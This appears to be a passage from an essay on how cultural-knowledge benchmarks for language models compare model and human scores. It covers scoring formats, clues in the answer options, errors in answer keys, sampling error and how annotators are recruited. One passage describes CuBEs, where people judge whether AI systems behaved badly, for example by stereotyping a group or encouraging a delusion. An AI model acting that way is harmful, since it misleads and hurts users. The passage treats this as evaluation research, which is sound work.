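All-or-nothing credit also makes gaps look larger. If errors on a question's four statements are independent, a model that scores 61.5% judges 88.6% of single statements correctly, because 0.886 to the fourth power is about 0.615. On the same assumption, people who score 92.4% would judge 98% of single statements correctly. The 31-point gap in whole-question scores is then a gap of about 9 points on single statements. These conversions are rough because errors on the same question are unlikely to be fully independent.

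They also assume that people would score 92.4% on the harder form, which nobody has shown. If people got 95% of single statements right, they would score 81%, still well above o1 and GPT-4o. People quite possibly would be well ahead of both models, but the size of their lead on this form is unknown until people from each country judge the same statements one at a time.

### What the options give away

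Chiu and colleagues had a good reason to want a harder form, because multiple-choice options can contain clues that let a model pick the right one without knowing the custom. A simple rule that picked the option that best matched the country's name scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same.

The correct option in the question about the language of Japan is "Japanese". A question about when Iranian families gather to celebrate Nowruz hardly measures knowledge of Iran, because three of its options are only dates, such as January 1st, and the fourth repeats the name of the festival.

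Some of what the rule picks up is shallow knowledge. A model that connects henna with India has learned something about India, even if it can't identify who wears henna or when. Local people can use the same clues, but they don't need them on most questions because they know the custom. The multiple-choice score therefore probably overstates models' cultural knowledge more than people's.

So o1's 89.6% may overstate what it knew, and its 61% may understate it. The drop reflects the loss of clues, stricter scoring, and the difficulty of judging what is "typical" without alternatives to compare. The harder form's lower chance score may also account for part of it.

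*CultureForest* (2026), a newer test, offers a way to separate some of these causes. It has 5,378 items covering 53 countries and regions, and each item comes in three forms. The easy form is multiple choice, the medium form requires an independent judgement on each option, and the hard form requires an answer in the model's own words, with no options. Because the items are the same, a change in a model's score must come from the form. Giving each form to a different group of people would show how much people also depend on seeing the options. The groups would have to be separate because anyone who had seen the multiple-choice options would carry them over to the hard form.

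### Questions with more than one correct answer

Chiu and colleagues found that models often struggle with questions that have several correct answers and tend to settle on one. An example is which utensils Chinese people usually use. Among the first 25 questions in the first version's data file, three have two correct answers. One of the three is about how Lebanese people typically welcome each other. A firm handshake and three kisses on the cheeks are both correct, but a single kiss is not.

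In the harder form, a model that accepts chopsticks, wrongly rejects spoons and judges the other two options correctly gets no credit, despite making only one mistake in four judgements. Every question requires four judgements, whether it has one correct answer or two, so a lower score on questions with two can't be due to extra opportunities for error. It is better evidence of a tendency to reject the second answer.

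On questions with two correct answers, people had to tick both, but someone working through a questionnaire may well stop after the first option that looks right. If people score lower on these questions than on those with one answer, the cause could be haste, while the same drop in a model's score could come from treating every question as having one answer. The answer key would also affect a comparison of the two drops, because an option counts as correct only if enough people ticked it. If half of the checkers forgot to tick a second answer, that answer becomes wrong, and anyone who later accepts it gets the question wrong.

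### Scores for different regions

Chiu and colleagues also compared models region by region. All the models did worse on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East. GPT-4o did better than local developers' models, beating Mistral's on European culture and DeepSeek's on Chinese culture. These results date from 2024 and are a poor guide to how models rank today, but the regional pattern raises the question of whether people's scores also vary by region.

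The human score reported with the test is a single average across all 45 countries and regions, with Egyptians answering the Egyptian questions, Peruvians the Peruvian ones, and so on. A low model score on North Africa could mean that models know less about the region. It could also mean that the North African questions are harder or vaguer, in which case North Africans would do worse on them too. Only a separate human score for each region could distinguish these explanations.

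The checkers' scores would not be much use for this purpose. Every single-answer question in the test has a checker average of 80% or 100%, so the regional averages would all fall within the same 20 points. The rule would have removed more questions where people disagreed more, and the remaining ones would look nearly as easy as those anywhere else. The share of drafts rejected in each region would be more informative. The same five or so people also seem to have answered most of a country's questions, so a regional human score would depend on very few people. If one of those five grew up in an unusual family, a fifth of the country's human score would reflect it.

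The number of questions per region also limits what anyone can conclude. The first version has 211 questions on East Asia and 150 on South America, but only 27 on the United States and Canada together and 26 on Australia and New Zealand. A model that got 60% of those 26 right would have a 95% interval of about 41% to 79%. The overall human score is an average over questions, so Americans and Canadians contribute about 2% of it and East Asians 17%. It is therefore not the score of a typical person, either in the world or in the places the test covers.

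### Newer model scores

The most recent results come from *x1* (2026), a study of models that learn to choose which language to reason in. It used CulturalBench as one of its tests and ran most models both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| o4-mini-high | – | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8% | 81.3% |
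| Qwen3-14B | 75.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8% | 70.9% |

The results table in *x1* gives the name of the test but not the form, though the numbers look like multiple-choice scores. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 7 points above GPT-4o's 61.5% on the harder form, which would be surprising for a model small enough to run on a laptop if it had taken that form too. The weakest model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model, got 29.6% without reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

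Reasoning raised the score of every model in the table by 2 to 5 points, so a cultural test partly measures how carefully the test-taker reads the question and compares the options. A person hurrying through a paid questionnaire may not take that care. The models in the table are from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. If the scores are for the multiple-choice form, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 3 points behind the checkers' 92.4% and level with 89.1%, which is roughly the most a new respondent could expect to score.

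## Separate tests in which people answer the finished questions

The most direct way to learn how new respondents would score on a finished test is to give it to some of them. The 89.1% ceiling for CulturalBench was calculated from published totals, and a separate human test could have replaced that calculation with a measurement. New respondents have no part in making the answer key, so they have no guaranteed minimum score. They can also all disagree with the key on the same question, which makes their answers a check on the key.

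Human and model scores are comparable only if people get the same questions in the same format, with the same instructions and similar time and tools. A difference in format alone can reverse the result. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on photographs and recipes of dishes from ten countries, using both yes/no questions, such as whether a photograph shows a named dish, and multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-5.5 got 81.4% on the yes/no questions and 95.4% on the multiple-choice ones. People answered yes/no questions and averaged 86.9%, higher than any model in that format. A reader who compared that average with the models' multiple-choice scores would conclude that ten of the 12 models had beaten people.

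Other conditions probably differed too. The models got each question in the language of the dish's country, but few people can read all ten languages, so the human test probably used translations. The models' answers were also limited to 64 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left little room for written reasoning. This may have lowered their scores, although step-by-step reasoning added only 1 to 2 points on a harder task in the same test.

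### Five people who made the same mistakes

Zeng and colleagues had five of their own colleagues, with backgrounds in East Asian, European, South Asian, Chinese regional and global cuisine, answer 350 of the test's 4,870 questions. They each got between 301 and 306 right (86.00% to 87.43%), and their majority answer was right on 304 (86.86%). Unlike the villagers' vote in the earlier example, this majority vote was no more accurate than the five people were on average.

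If five people each have an 86.86% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three are right is 0.8686⁵ + 5 × 0.8686⁴ × 0.1314 + 10 × 0.8686³ × 0.1314², or about 98%. Their majority vote would get about six of the 350 questions wrong, whereas the real vote missed 46.

The agreement between annotators shows how far their mistakes overlapped. Zeng and colleagues report an average pairwise agreement of 0.946. If this is the share of matching answers, two annotators differed on about 19 questions. Two people differ on a yes/no question only when one of them is wrong, so about 19 of the roughly 92 mistakes the two made between them were not shared. The other 73 came from about 37 questions that both got wrong, compared with the six expected if their mistakes were independent. (If 0.946 is corrected for chance agreement, the overlap was even larger.)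 The totals also imply that all five annotators gave the same wrong answer to between 19 and 32 questions, whereas independent mistakes would probably have produced no such question.

Consensus theory also shows that the food annotators agreed with each other much more than with the key. Using only their answers and correcting the match rate for guessing, one would estimate that each person knew about 94% of the shared answers. Their scores against the key, also corrected for guessing, give a figure of 74%. In Romney and colleagues' student quiz, the two figures differed by only five points.

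### Is the key wrong, or are the people?

A faulty answer key would produce this pattern. The answers come from MeishiChina, a Chinese website where users post recipes, and 387 of the 587 dishes are foreign. A dish therefore counts as Italian if a user of the site posted it as Italian. An audit removed 25 items with the wrong cuisine and corrected the labels of 11 others. For example, "Mexican bread", a type of Chinese bakery product, had been filed under Mexican cuisine. If similar errors remain, five knowledgeable people would all answer no and be marked wrong.

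The direction of the mistakes fits this explanation. Half the answers in the key are yes, but Zeng and colleagues found that people and models answered no 58% to 65% of the time. A person who answered no to 58% of 350 questions with this even split and made 46 mistakes must have wrongly rejected 37 correct pairings and wrongly accepted nine incorrect ones.

Obscure questions could have the same effect, because a cautious person may answer no when a photograph doesn't show enough to confirm a list of ingredients. Some types of question were much harder than others for models. GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% on matching a photograph to a cooking method, but 57.8% on judging whether two photographs showed dishes from the same cuisine. If people found the same types hard, a few of those types could account for most of the 46 mistakes.

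Shared misconceptions are also possible, but they seem less likely to explain most of the overlap among people with such different culinary backgrounds. The annotators were colleagues, and discussing difficult questions would have made their answers more alike. But Zeng et al. state that the annotators worked independently, and nothing published suggests otherwise.

Wrong labels and questions with too little information are the most plausible main causes. Zeng and colleagues argue instead that the high agreement among annotators confirms that the labels are reliable. But agreement supports the answer key only where the annotators' shared answer matches it, and on at least 19 or so questions all five chose the opposite answer. Specialists could settle this by examining those questions. If the key were wrong on 30 questions that all five had "missed", the human score would rise from 87% to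 95%. The model scores would also change, depending on how the models answered those 30.

### What similar scores from different backgrounds imply

The five annotators' scores were within five questions of each other, and any two of the specialists gave different answers on only about 19 questions, so culinary background seems to have made little difference. The scores could also have been close if the European specialist had done better on Italian dishes and worse on Chinese ones, but the specialists would then have disagreed more often. Most of the questions probably test whether a picture matches a description, which people can often judge without knowing the cuisine well, so the 86.9% is weak evidence of how well people know their own food.

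In a second human test in the same work, people chose which of four Chinese regional cuisines a dish belonged to. The test had 100 questions and covered 16 cuisines.

| Background | Score |
|---|---|
| Sichuan and Hunan | 65% |
| Cantonese and Fujian | 55% |
| Shandong and Northeastern | 63% |
| Zhejiang and Huaiyang | 60% |
| Generalist food critic | 63% |
| Average | 61.2% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% |

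These people agreed less (0.634), and voting raised their score by almost 8 points. If their mistakes had been independent, voting would have raised it to a little over 80%, so they still shared many errors.

Zeng and colleagues report that the people's vote scored 12.9 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, which each got 56.1%. The average person led by only 5.1 points. The lead may also depend on which pictures people saw. Claude got 60.3% from photographs of finished dishes and 51.9% from photographs of the cooking steps. If the people mostly saw finished dishes, their average was only about a point higher than Claude's score on those photographs. Giving GPT-5 the name of the dish instead of a photograph made an even bigger difference, raising its score from 58.2% to 69.8%, about the same as the people's vote.

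### How far chance can move a score

Even when people and models do the same task, their scores depend on which questions are in the sample. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 304 right out of 350, the margin is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. The uncertainty is somewhat larger if several questions are about the same dish, because a person who doesn't recognise the dish may miss all of them.

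With few questions, the margin becomes very wide. Someone who gets 12 of 15 right has a score of 80%, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. (This range comes from the Wilson method, which is more reliable than the simple formula for small samples.)

KULTURE Bench, a 2024 test of Korean culture, used samples of this size. Each question gives five options for the missing idiom in a news article, the missing line of a poem, or the right headline for an article. The human test had 15 questions of each type. The participants were 20 graduate students in Korean studies, who served as experts, and 20 undergraduates from other fields. Both groups outscored the models, whose results on the full test were as follows.

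| Model | Idioms | Poetry | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clova X | 69.1% | 37.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 | 51.5% | 45.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.6% | 25.6% | 77.7% |
| Tiangong | 26.9% | 14.6% | 70.6% |

These models are now outdated, but the design still shows what a small sample can and cannot establish. On poetry, the models scored low enough that people could do much better. On headlines, Clova X, a Korean model, scored 92.8%, so even a perfect human score would be only about 7 points higher, or about one question in 15. A model that gets 92.8% of such questions right in the long run will get all 15 right about a third of the time, and 13 or fewer about three times in ten.

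Adding more participants would not solve this problem. If 20 people answer the same 15 questions, researchers can learn a good deal from the 300 answers about how Korean students handle those 15 idioms, but much less about how they would handle the other idioms in the test.

### Comparing answers question by question

A comparison is more precise when the person and the model answer the same questions and the researcher compares their answers one by one, which is called pairing. Pairing removes the risk that one of them happened to get easier questions. Suppose a person gets 304 of 350 questions right and a model gets 285 right, with their answers divided as follows.

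| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 275 | 29 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 36 |

The person leads by 19 questions, or 5.4 points. If the two had answered separate random samples of 350 questions, the margin of error on this gap would also be 5.4 points, and the lead would be barely distinguishable from zero. Because both answered the same 350 questions, their answers can be paired, and only the 39 questions that one got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(39 − 19²/350)/350, or about 3.5 points, so the lead is much clearer.

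Pairing narrows the margin here because the person and the model get many of the same questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on about 95 questions, and the margin would again be 5.4 points.

Zeng and colleagues compare people's scores on 350 questions with GPT-5.5's score on the full test. If the two are treated as separate samples, people lead by 5.5 points, with a range of roughly 2 to 9. The model's answers to the same 350 questions already exist, so a paired comparison would require no new testing. But it would not correct any errors in the answer key, and on these questions the key is probably a greater source of doubt than chance.

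### A sample with a different mix of questions

A small human test can also contain a different mix of questions from the full test. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,323 social norms, each labelled as universal, such as the ban on torture, or specific to a culture, such as the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. Two trained annotators with backgrounds in language technology and culture took three versions of the test, each with 100 norms, and a third person settled their disagreements.

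People scored 94% when labeling norms as universal or specific. Half of the norms they labeled were universal, compared with 29% in the full test. Many models made far more mistakes on universal norms than on specific ones, so the mix affects their scores. Readers can use the published error rates to calculate what each model would have scored on an even mix.

| Model | Full test | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
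| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 63.3% |

GPT-4.1 scored 17 points below the people on the published figures, and 31 points below them when compared on the same mix of questions. DeepSeek-V3 moves from just below the human score to just above it, but the human sample covered only 100 norms, so that difference means little.

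The 94% is also the score of a small panel, in which a third person settled disagreements between two annotators. The two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, which means that they gave the same label to about 89 of the 100 norms. Depending on how often the third person picked the correct label for the other 11, the average annotator scored between 88.5% and 94.5%. Each model gave one answer, and no one corrected it.

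In the second version, the annotators and models chose where a norm came from out of four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". The annotators got 81% overall, with 92% on universal norms and 78% on specific ones. GPT-5.4 matched them on universal norms, and Claude Opus 4.7 got about 96%. Liang and colleagues report error rates that imply GPT-5.4 got at most 72% on specific norms and Claude at most 74%. There were so few specific norms that the annotators' lead over Claude on them is within the margin of error.

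The wrong answers may be more informative than the total scores. People chose a wrong country for 12% of the specific norms. In two thirds of these cases, they chose the only one of the three wrong options that was from the same region as the correct country. GPT-5.4 chose a wrong country for 23% of the norms, and only about half of its wrong choices were from the correct region.

The third version asked a separate yes/no question about whether the norm was specific to each of the four countries. People scored 85%. The correct answer is usually no, because a specific norm has one correct country among the four and a universal norm has none. Someone who answered no every time would score 82% on a sample with the same mix as the full test. GPT-5.4's error rates imply that it got roughly 88% of single judgements right, even though it failed to recognise the correct country for 55% of specific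 norms. If the human figure also counts single judgements, neither score is a good measure of how many customs people or models can match to the right country.

### Few people and few cultures

The margins so far cover only the choice of questions, but the choice of people also adds uncertainty, which is easy to overlook when a test has hundreds of questions. In the test on Chinese regional cuisines, the five people's scores ranged from 55% to 65%. If those five were drawn at random from a larger group of food specialists, the 95% interval for that group's average on the same questions would be about 56% to 66%. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 57.1%, which is within that interval, so the average person's lead over it could be due to which five people took the test.

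The five food annotators who answered 350 questions had nearly identical scores, so the same calculation gives a very narrow interval. But they were colleagues of the researchers rather than a random sample of the people who eat these dishes, so no formula based on their scores can show how people unlike them would have done.

The number of cultures matters in the same way. Suppose a test has 500 questions from each of four countries, and people lead a model by 12, 6 and 1 points in three of them and trail by 3 in the fourth, for an average lead of 4 points. If people and the model both score around 80%, the margin of error calculated from the 2,000 questions is about 2.5 points, which is smaller than the lead. But for a claim about countries in general, the margin is about 10 points, because there are only four country results and they vary widely. Writing another 10,000 questions about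 the same four countries would barely reduce it.

A model's score can change a lot from one country to another. GPT-5.1 got 48.9% when it had to identify Chinese regional cuisines, but 80% when Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 dishes from an Italian recipe site. The Italian sample is small, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance alone. If people outscored a model on Chinese cuisine, that would therefore be poor evidence that they would also do so on Italian cuisine, which would need its own human test. Liang and colleagues drew on norms from 49 countries but had only two annotators, who could not have been locals in more than a few of them, so their human score measures the performance of informed outsiders.

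### What to report about the people

Readers can judge these problems only if researchers describe the human test in enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* was written for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its list of reporting items would work for cultural tests with few changes. The list covers the number of people, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them, including anything that might have biased the sample. It also covers the time allowed and spent, the tools available, the incentives, any problems during the test, and any differences between the human and model tests, such as people answering only some of the questions.

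The standard illustrates the expected level of detail with an invented example. Fifteen experts have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI. They earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for a high score. They average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, and all but one rate their effort at least 8 out of 10.

The descriptions of the three cultural tests include some of this information. The food annotators were volunteers, and the participants in KULTURE Bench each received a coffee voucher. Liang and colleagues describe their annotators' training, and they gave the annotators guidelines that matched the models' instructions. But the descriptions do not mention a time limit or whether people could search the internet. Internet access can change what a score on a test of customs means, because someone who can look up an unfamiliar idiom or a Tongan custom is being tested partly on their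 ability to search, while a model without internet access has to answer from what it learned in training.

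## How the choice of people changes the human score

A phrase such as "Peruvian annotators" can cover very different people. Someone who grew up in Lima and left for Madrid 20 years ago may know how families celebrate a baptism but not how passengers now pay for a bus. Someone who moved to Lima at 25 and raised children there may know far more about its schools than the first person does. The recruitment criteria determine whether either of them counts as a local, and so they affect the human score.

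### Who counts as a local?

The table below compares the criteria for CulturalBench and BLEND with those for two newer tests, which use pictures instead of written questions. In *VIDEONORMS*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether characters in short clips from American and Chinese television series were following a social norm. In *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) used pairs of images that differ in one culturally important detail. In one pair, a guest at a Japanese celebration gives a plate decorated with either three fish or four. Four is a bad choice because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death.

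| Test | Annotators | People per item |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Nationals who mainly lived in the country before age 18 | 5 |
| BLEND | Native speakers from the place who had spent over half their lives there | 5 |
| VideoNorms | Lifelong residents who grew up with one language and identified with one culture | 3, plus 2 for split votes |
| NormViz | Prolific users from the country, in some cases of a particular ethnicity, who passed a trial | 3 |

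The emigrant in Madrid meets the criteria for CulturalBench and could also meet BLEND's, since a 40-year-old who left Peru at 21 has spent just over half their life there. They would not qualify for VideoNorms. The immigrant in Lima would not qualify for any of the three tests, however well they know the city.

VideoNorms has the narrowest group, with three American and three Chinese annotators who were all between 25 and 29 and had bachelor's degrees. Such strict criteria keep one person's answers from mixing the norms of two cultures. They also exclude many people with an ordinary upbringing in either country, such as an American who grew up speaking Spanish and English, or a Chinese person who spoke Cantonese at home and Mandarin at school.

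CulturalBench's use of English also favours educated, urban people in countries where they are more likely to speak it well, even though the criteria do not mention education or class. BLEND asked its questions in local languages, including Hausa for Northern Nigeria, which it treats separately, whereas CulturalBench has one pool for all of Nigeria. If both tests reported a "Nigerian" score, the two scores would describe different populations.

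### How a qualification test raises the score

To qualify for the main task, NormViz's annotators had to label at least four of five pairs of images correctly. Each image showed behaviour that was appropriate, inappropriate or neutral in the country, and a pair counted as correct only if both labels matched the ones the researchers had already decided.

This trial reliably excludes people who click at random, since they would get both images right one time in nine and pass about once in 1,400 attempts. But it also excludes attentive people who know less. Suppose that half of a country's people label 90% of such pairs correctly and the other half 60%, for an average of 75%. In the first half, 92% will pass the trial, compared with 34% in the second. Those who pass will average 82% on new pairs, solely because of how they were selected. A model that scores 78% would be above the country's average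 but below the average of those who passed.

A trial can also exclude people for following a different custom. If the researchers' label reflects the practice of the capital, a villager who labels the image by village practice fails. Yerukola and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing pairs they considered unambiguous. Researchers can avoid it with an attention check that needs no cultural knowledge, such as an instruction to choose the second option. This would catch most careless people without selecting the rest for what they know.

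Training can have a similar effect. Varimalla and colleagues trained each annotator on 20 items and reviewed their answers, which showed the annotators how the researchers apply categories such as "criticism" or "admiration". If these annotators later took the test to provide a human score, that score would partly reflect their training, so a fair comparison would give the models the same 20 examples.

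### Who is available online?

Recruitment criteria can only select from people who signed up. Chiu and colleagues published the age and student status of CulturalBench's annotators, and the differences between regions are large.

| Region | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 60 or over | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa | 68.6% | 0.7% | 52.6% |
| Southeast Asia | 56.8% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| South Asia | 50.4% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
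| East Asia | 47.5% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Oceania | 31.6% | 7.8% | 21.8% |
| North America | 26.8% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Northern Europe | 15.2% | 7.6% | 9.1% |

The figures cover annotators for the whole collection, before the agreement check removed any questions, and do not separate question writers from checkers. They also record 61% of the Northern European annotators as Asian, which suggests either a very unusual sample or an error in the table. The broad pattern is still fairly clear. The North African annotators are mostly young, many of them students, and the East Asian group includes nobody over 60, although the region includes Japan, where many people are over that age.

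The age of the people chosen affects both the questions in the test and the human score. Suppose 90% of people over 40 know a mourning custom, but only 40% of younger people do. In a country where half of adults are over 40, 65% of adults know it, and a question about it has a 43% chance of getting agreement from at least four of five randomly chosen adults. Almost 99% of the North African annotators were under 40. With five people from a pool like that, the chance drops to 9%. A question about student slang would be more likely to get agreement from that pool than from randomly chosen adults. The finished test would then suit young people, who would also supply the human score.

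Some regions have few people to choose from. Chiu and colleagues included only regions with at least ten active annotators on Prolific, and Bangladesh had fewer than 30. They let each writer contribute at most seven questions, so Bangladesh's 45 final questions needed at least seven writers. If the writers came from the same pool and did not also serve as checkers, they and the five checkers would account for at least 12 people. That would leave fewer than 18 people who had not worked on the questions to take a separate human test, and fewer still if the writers of rejected questions were also excluded.

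### Customs that only part of a country knows

Some of CulturalBench's draft questions about Welsh customs failed when a general British pool checked them. Most of the replies were "I don't have knowledge", unsurprisingly for people living in England. Chiu and colleagues then gave rejected questions of this kind to narrower groups, such as people living in Wales.

A question about a minority's custom has very little chance of passing a national check. Suppose a third of a country's people belong to a minority group, and nine in ten of them know a custom that nobody else knows. Then 30% of the country knows it. If only those people give the answer, the probability that at least four of five random annotators give it is 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 3%. About 69% of the pool must know the custom for the question to have an even chance of passing.

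The effect on the human score depends on how many questions the writers produce about the group's own customs. Suppose they write 200 of these and 800 about customs that 90% of people know, and a model correctly answers 10% of the 200 and 90% of the 800.

| | All drafts | After a national check | After the group rechecks its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known customs | 800 | 735 | 735 |
| The group's customs | 200 | 6 | 184 |
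| Average score, whole country | 78.0% | 89.5% | 78.0% |
| Average score, people who follow the customs | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Model's score | 74.0% | 89.3% | 74.0% |

The national check removes nearly all of the group's questions, so the country's average rises by more than 11 points. The model then seems to know as much as people do, and readers can't tell from its score that it knows almost none of the customs of a third of the population. Members of the group know about 180 of the 200 customs but can get credit for only five or six.

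The recheck restores the questions but also makes the choice of respondents much more important. On the restored test, a random sample of the country scores 78%, while people who answer only about customs they grew up with score 90%. Both are reasonable human scores for the same test and answer key. The model is 4 points behind the random sample and 16 points behind the second group.

A minority can fare worse when everyone has an answer but the answers differ. If 70% of a country eats one dish at New Year and 30% eats another, a question about the New Year dish has a 53% chance of passing with the majority's answer as the key and a 3% chance of passing with the minority's. Otherwise the researchers drop it. If the question passes, people from the minority who correctly name their own dish are usually marked wrong. This does not happen if the question names the group, or if enough annotators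 know both dishes and tick both.

Chiu and colleagues could recheck questions only for the United States and the United Kingdom, because Prolific did not offer a finer classification for most other places. A question about a custom from one Indian state had to pass a check by five people from anywhere in India. Some such questions still passed, including one in the final test about how young Yoruba people in Nigeria traditionally greet their elders (men prostrate themselves and women kneel). The Yoruba are a minority of Nigerians, so either many other Nigerians know the custom or the panel included several Yoruba people. The 3% figure applies only to customs that outsiders have not heard of, and outsiders have often heard of a large group's best-known customs.

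The recheck also changed the definition of a local. The first round used nationality and childhood residence, while the recheck used current residence ("living in Wales"). The new definition might include someone from London who moved to Cardiff last year, but it would exclude someone who grew up in a Welsh-speaking village and now lives in London.

### When people from the same place disagree

BLEND shows how much people agree when they answer questions without options to choose from. Myung and colleagues asked the same 500 questions in 16 countries and regions. They recruited annotators through Prolific for half of these places and directly for the other half, including Algeria, Ethiopia, North Korea and Assam. On average, the most common answer received 3.16 votes out of five, well short of the four that CulturalBench requires, even though each person could give up to three answers.

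Agreement on a single question could vary greatly by country. When asked what street food people like, all five Mexicans mentioned tacos and all five Azerbaijanis mentioned doner kebabs. In the United Kingdom, kebabs and burgers got two votes each. An answer got at least four votes in only eight of the 16 places, so a rule requiring four of the five people to agree would have removed the question for the other eight. British people presumably know their own street food as well as Mexicans do, but they have no single favourite, so a British person could score lower against a consensus key.

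People also differed in how often they replied "I don't know". On average, 1.01 out of five did so, with a low of 0.42 in South Korea and a high of 1.91 in Northern Nigeria. Myung and colleagues recruited directly in both places, so Prolific cannot explain the difference. The questions are a more likely cause, because they came from writers in all the countries, and people were most often stuck on sports and holidays, some of which hardly exist where they live.

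BLEND's treatment of "I don't know" replies also works against minority customs. Myung and colleagues discarded each one and asked someone else, until they had five answers or more than five people had failed to give one. When scoring models, they left out questions that three or more people could not answer. Under these rules, and with enough people to ask, a question about a custom that 30% of the pool knows has about a 3% chance of counting towards the score. The chance is almost the same under the four-of-five rule, although BLEND doesn't require the answers to agree. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the five people sometimes came from the same locality, in which case a local custom could instead be mistaken for a national one.

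Choosing very similar people does not guarantee agreement. In VideoNorms, a Google model first described a norm in each clip, and three annotators from the relevant country corrected its description. An item counted as agreed only if their versions matched on several points, including the context and the exact norm. The American annotators all agreed on 54.0% of items, and the Chinese annotators on 14.2%. The model's Chinese descriptions needed about twice as many corrections, which gave annotators more chances to differ, so the gap does not show that Chinese people agree less about manners. When annotators agreed on which norm was involved, they were about equally consistent in both countries on whether the character had followed it.

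*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) reports agreement within 12 countries, though on a different kind of question. Five people per country each read 31 short exchanges between a user and an AI system and judged whether the system had behaved badly, for example by stereotyping a group or encouraging a delusion. The paper measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which treats "yes" and "partially" as closer than "yes" and "no".

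| Country | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.543 |
| Egypt | 0.517 |
| United States | 0.359 |
| Germany | 0.195 |
| India | 0.132 |
| France | 0.103 |
| All 12 countries | 0.280 |

Pay does not explain the pattern, since the French annotators earned $13 an hour and the Nigerians $7. Whatever the cause, French people who agree so little with each other will often be marked wrong when the answer key is the French majority's answer, and so will a model. Ayad and colleagues found that the models they tested as judges agreed best with people in countries where people agreed with each other, such as Nigeria. A low model score for France could therefore result more from the lack of a shared answer than from ignorance of French attitudes.

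One of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, had an agreement of 0.633 with the human majority, more than double the 0.280 between individuals. A majority of five is steadier than one person's opinion, so a person compared with the majority of the others would probably also score above 0.280. The model's higher figure therefore does not show that it judges a culture better than its members do.

Ayad and colleagues also report that only one of 11 underlying questions had the same majority answer in all 12 countries. They interpret this as cultural variation, and some of it probably is. But they wrote separate exchanges for each country, so people were not judging identical material. Agreement was also so low in some countries, such as France and India, that a second panel from the same country might have reached a different majority answer. Annotators only had to be "nationally or ethnically affiliated"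 with the culture, which could include someone of Egyptian descent who has always lived in London.

### Insiders and outsiders on the same questions

If people who have never been to Peru can answer most of a test's Peruvian questions, the test measures something other than knowledge of Peru. The obvious check is to give the same finished questions to Peruvians and to outsiders. None of the tests discussed so far comes with such a comparison. The Welsh recheck is the closest, since a general British pool and Welsh residents saw the same questions. But Chiu and colleagues rechecked only questions that the first pool had failed, which guaranteed that pool a low score on them, and they don't say how many questions passed the second time.

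BLEND's data could support a partial comparison, because people in all 16 places answered the same questions about their own country or region. Marking the Spanish answers against the Mexican key would show how Spaniards would score on Mexico if they assumed it was like Spain. This would probably work better for Spain and Mexico than for most pairs of countries, because their answers were among the most similar. But it would miss what Spaniards know about how Mexico differs.

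A better design has each group answer its own questions and another group's. Suppose 50 Peruvians, 50 Bangladeshis and a model all answer both countries' questions and get these scores.

| | Peruvian questions | Bangladeshi questions |
|---|---|---|
| Peruvians | 85% | 45% |
| Bangladeshis | 40% | 80% |
| Model | 75% | 60% |

The outsiders' scores of 40% and 45% show what people can score through guessing, clues in the options and general knowledge. The model covers 35 of the 45 points between outsiders and locals (78%) on the Peruvian questions, and 15 of 35 (43%) on the Bangladeshi questions. Each group serves as the insiders once and the outsiders once, so averaging the results would largely cancel out any difference in test-taking skill between the two groups.

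### Which people should the score describe?

Whom to recruit depends on what the human score is meant to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and the result would be the percentage of them that the system outperforms. The paper proposes a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability, and it sets a minimum level of education because many everyday skills develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling.

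Their framework covers general abilities such as memory and reasoning, for which one sample can serve every test. A test of customs in 45 countries is different because almost everyone is an outsider to almost all of them. Suppose someone gets 90% on questions about their own country and 40% on the rest. If each country has the same number of questions, that person's total is 41%. The 40% is about what a simple rule of matching options to the country's name scored on CulturalBench. Hardly anyone could get CulturalBench's human score of 92.4%, which combines the answers of people from 45 countries and regions, each tested on their own country or region.

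Comparing a model with a representative adult therefore shows whether it knows more about the world's customs than one person does. The best argument for this comparison is that a model is also a single system, and people everywhere use the same one. But current models would win so easily that we would learn little from the result about whether they know Peru well enough for Peruvians. The education requirement also suits tests of customs less well than tests of reasoning, because in many countries it would exclude a large share of older and rural people, who may know the most about farming rituals or funerals.

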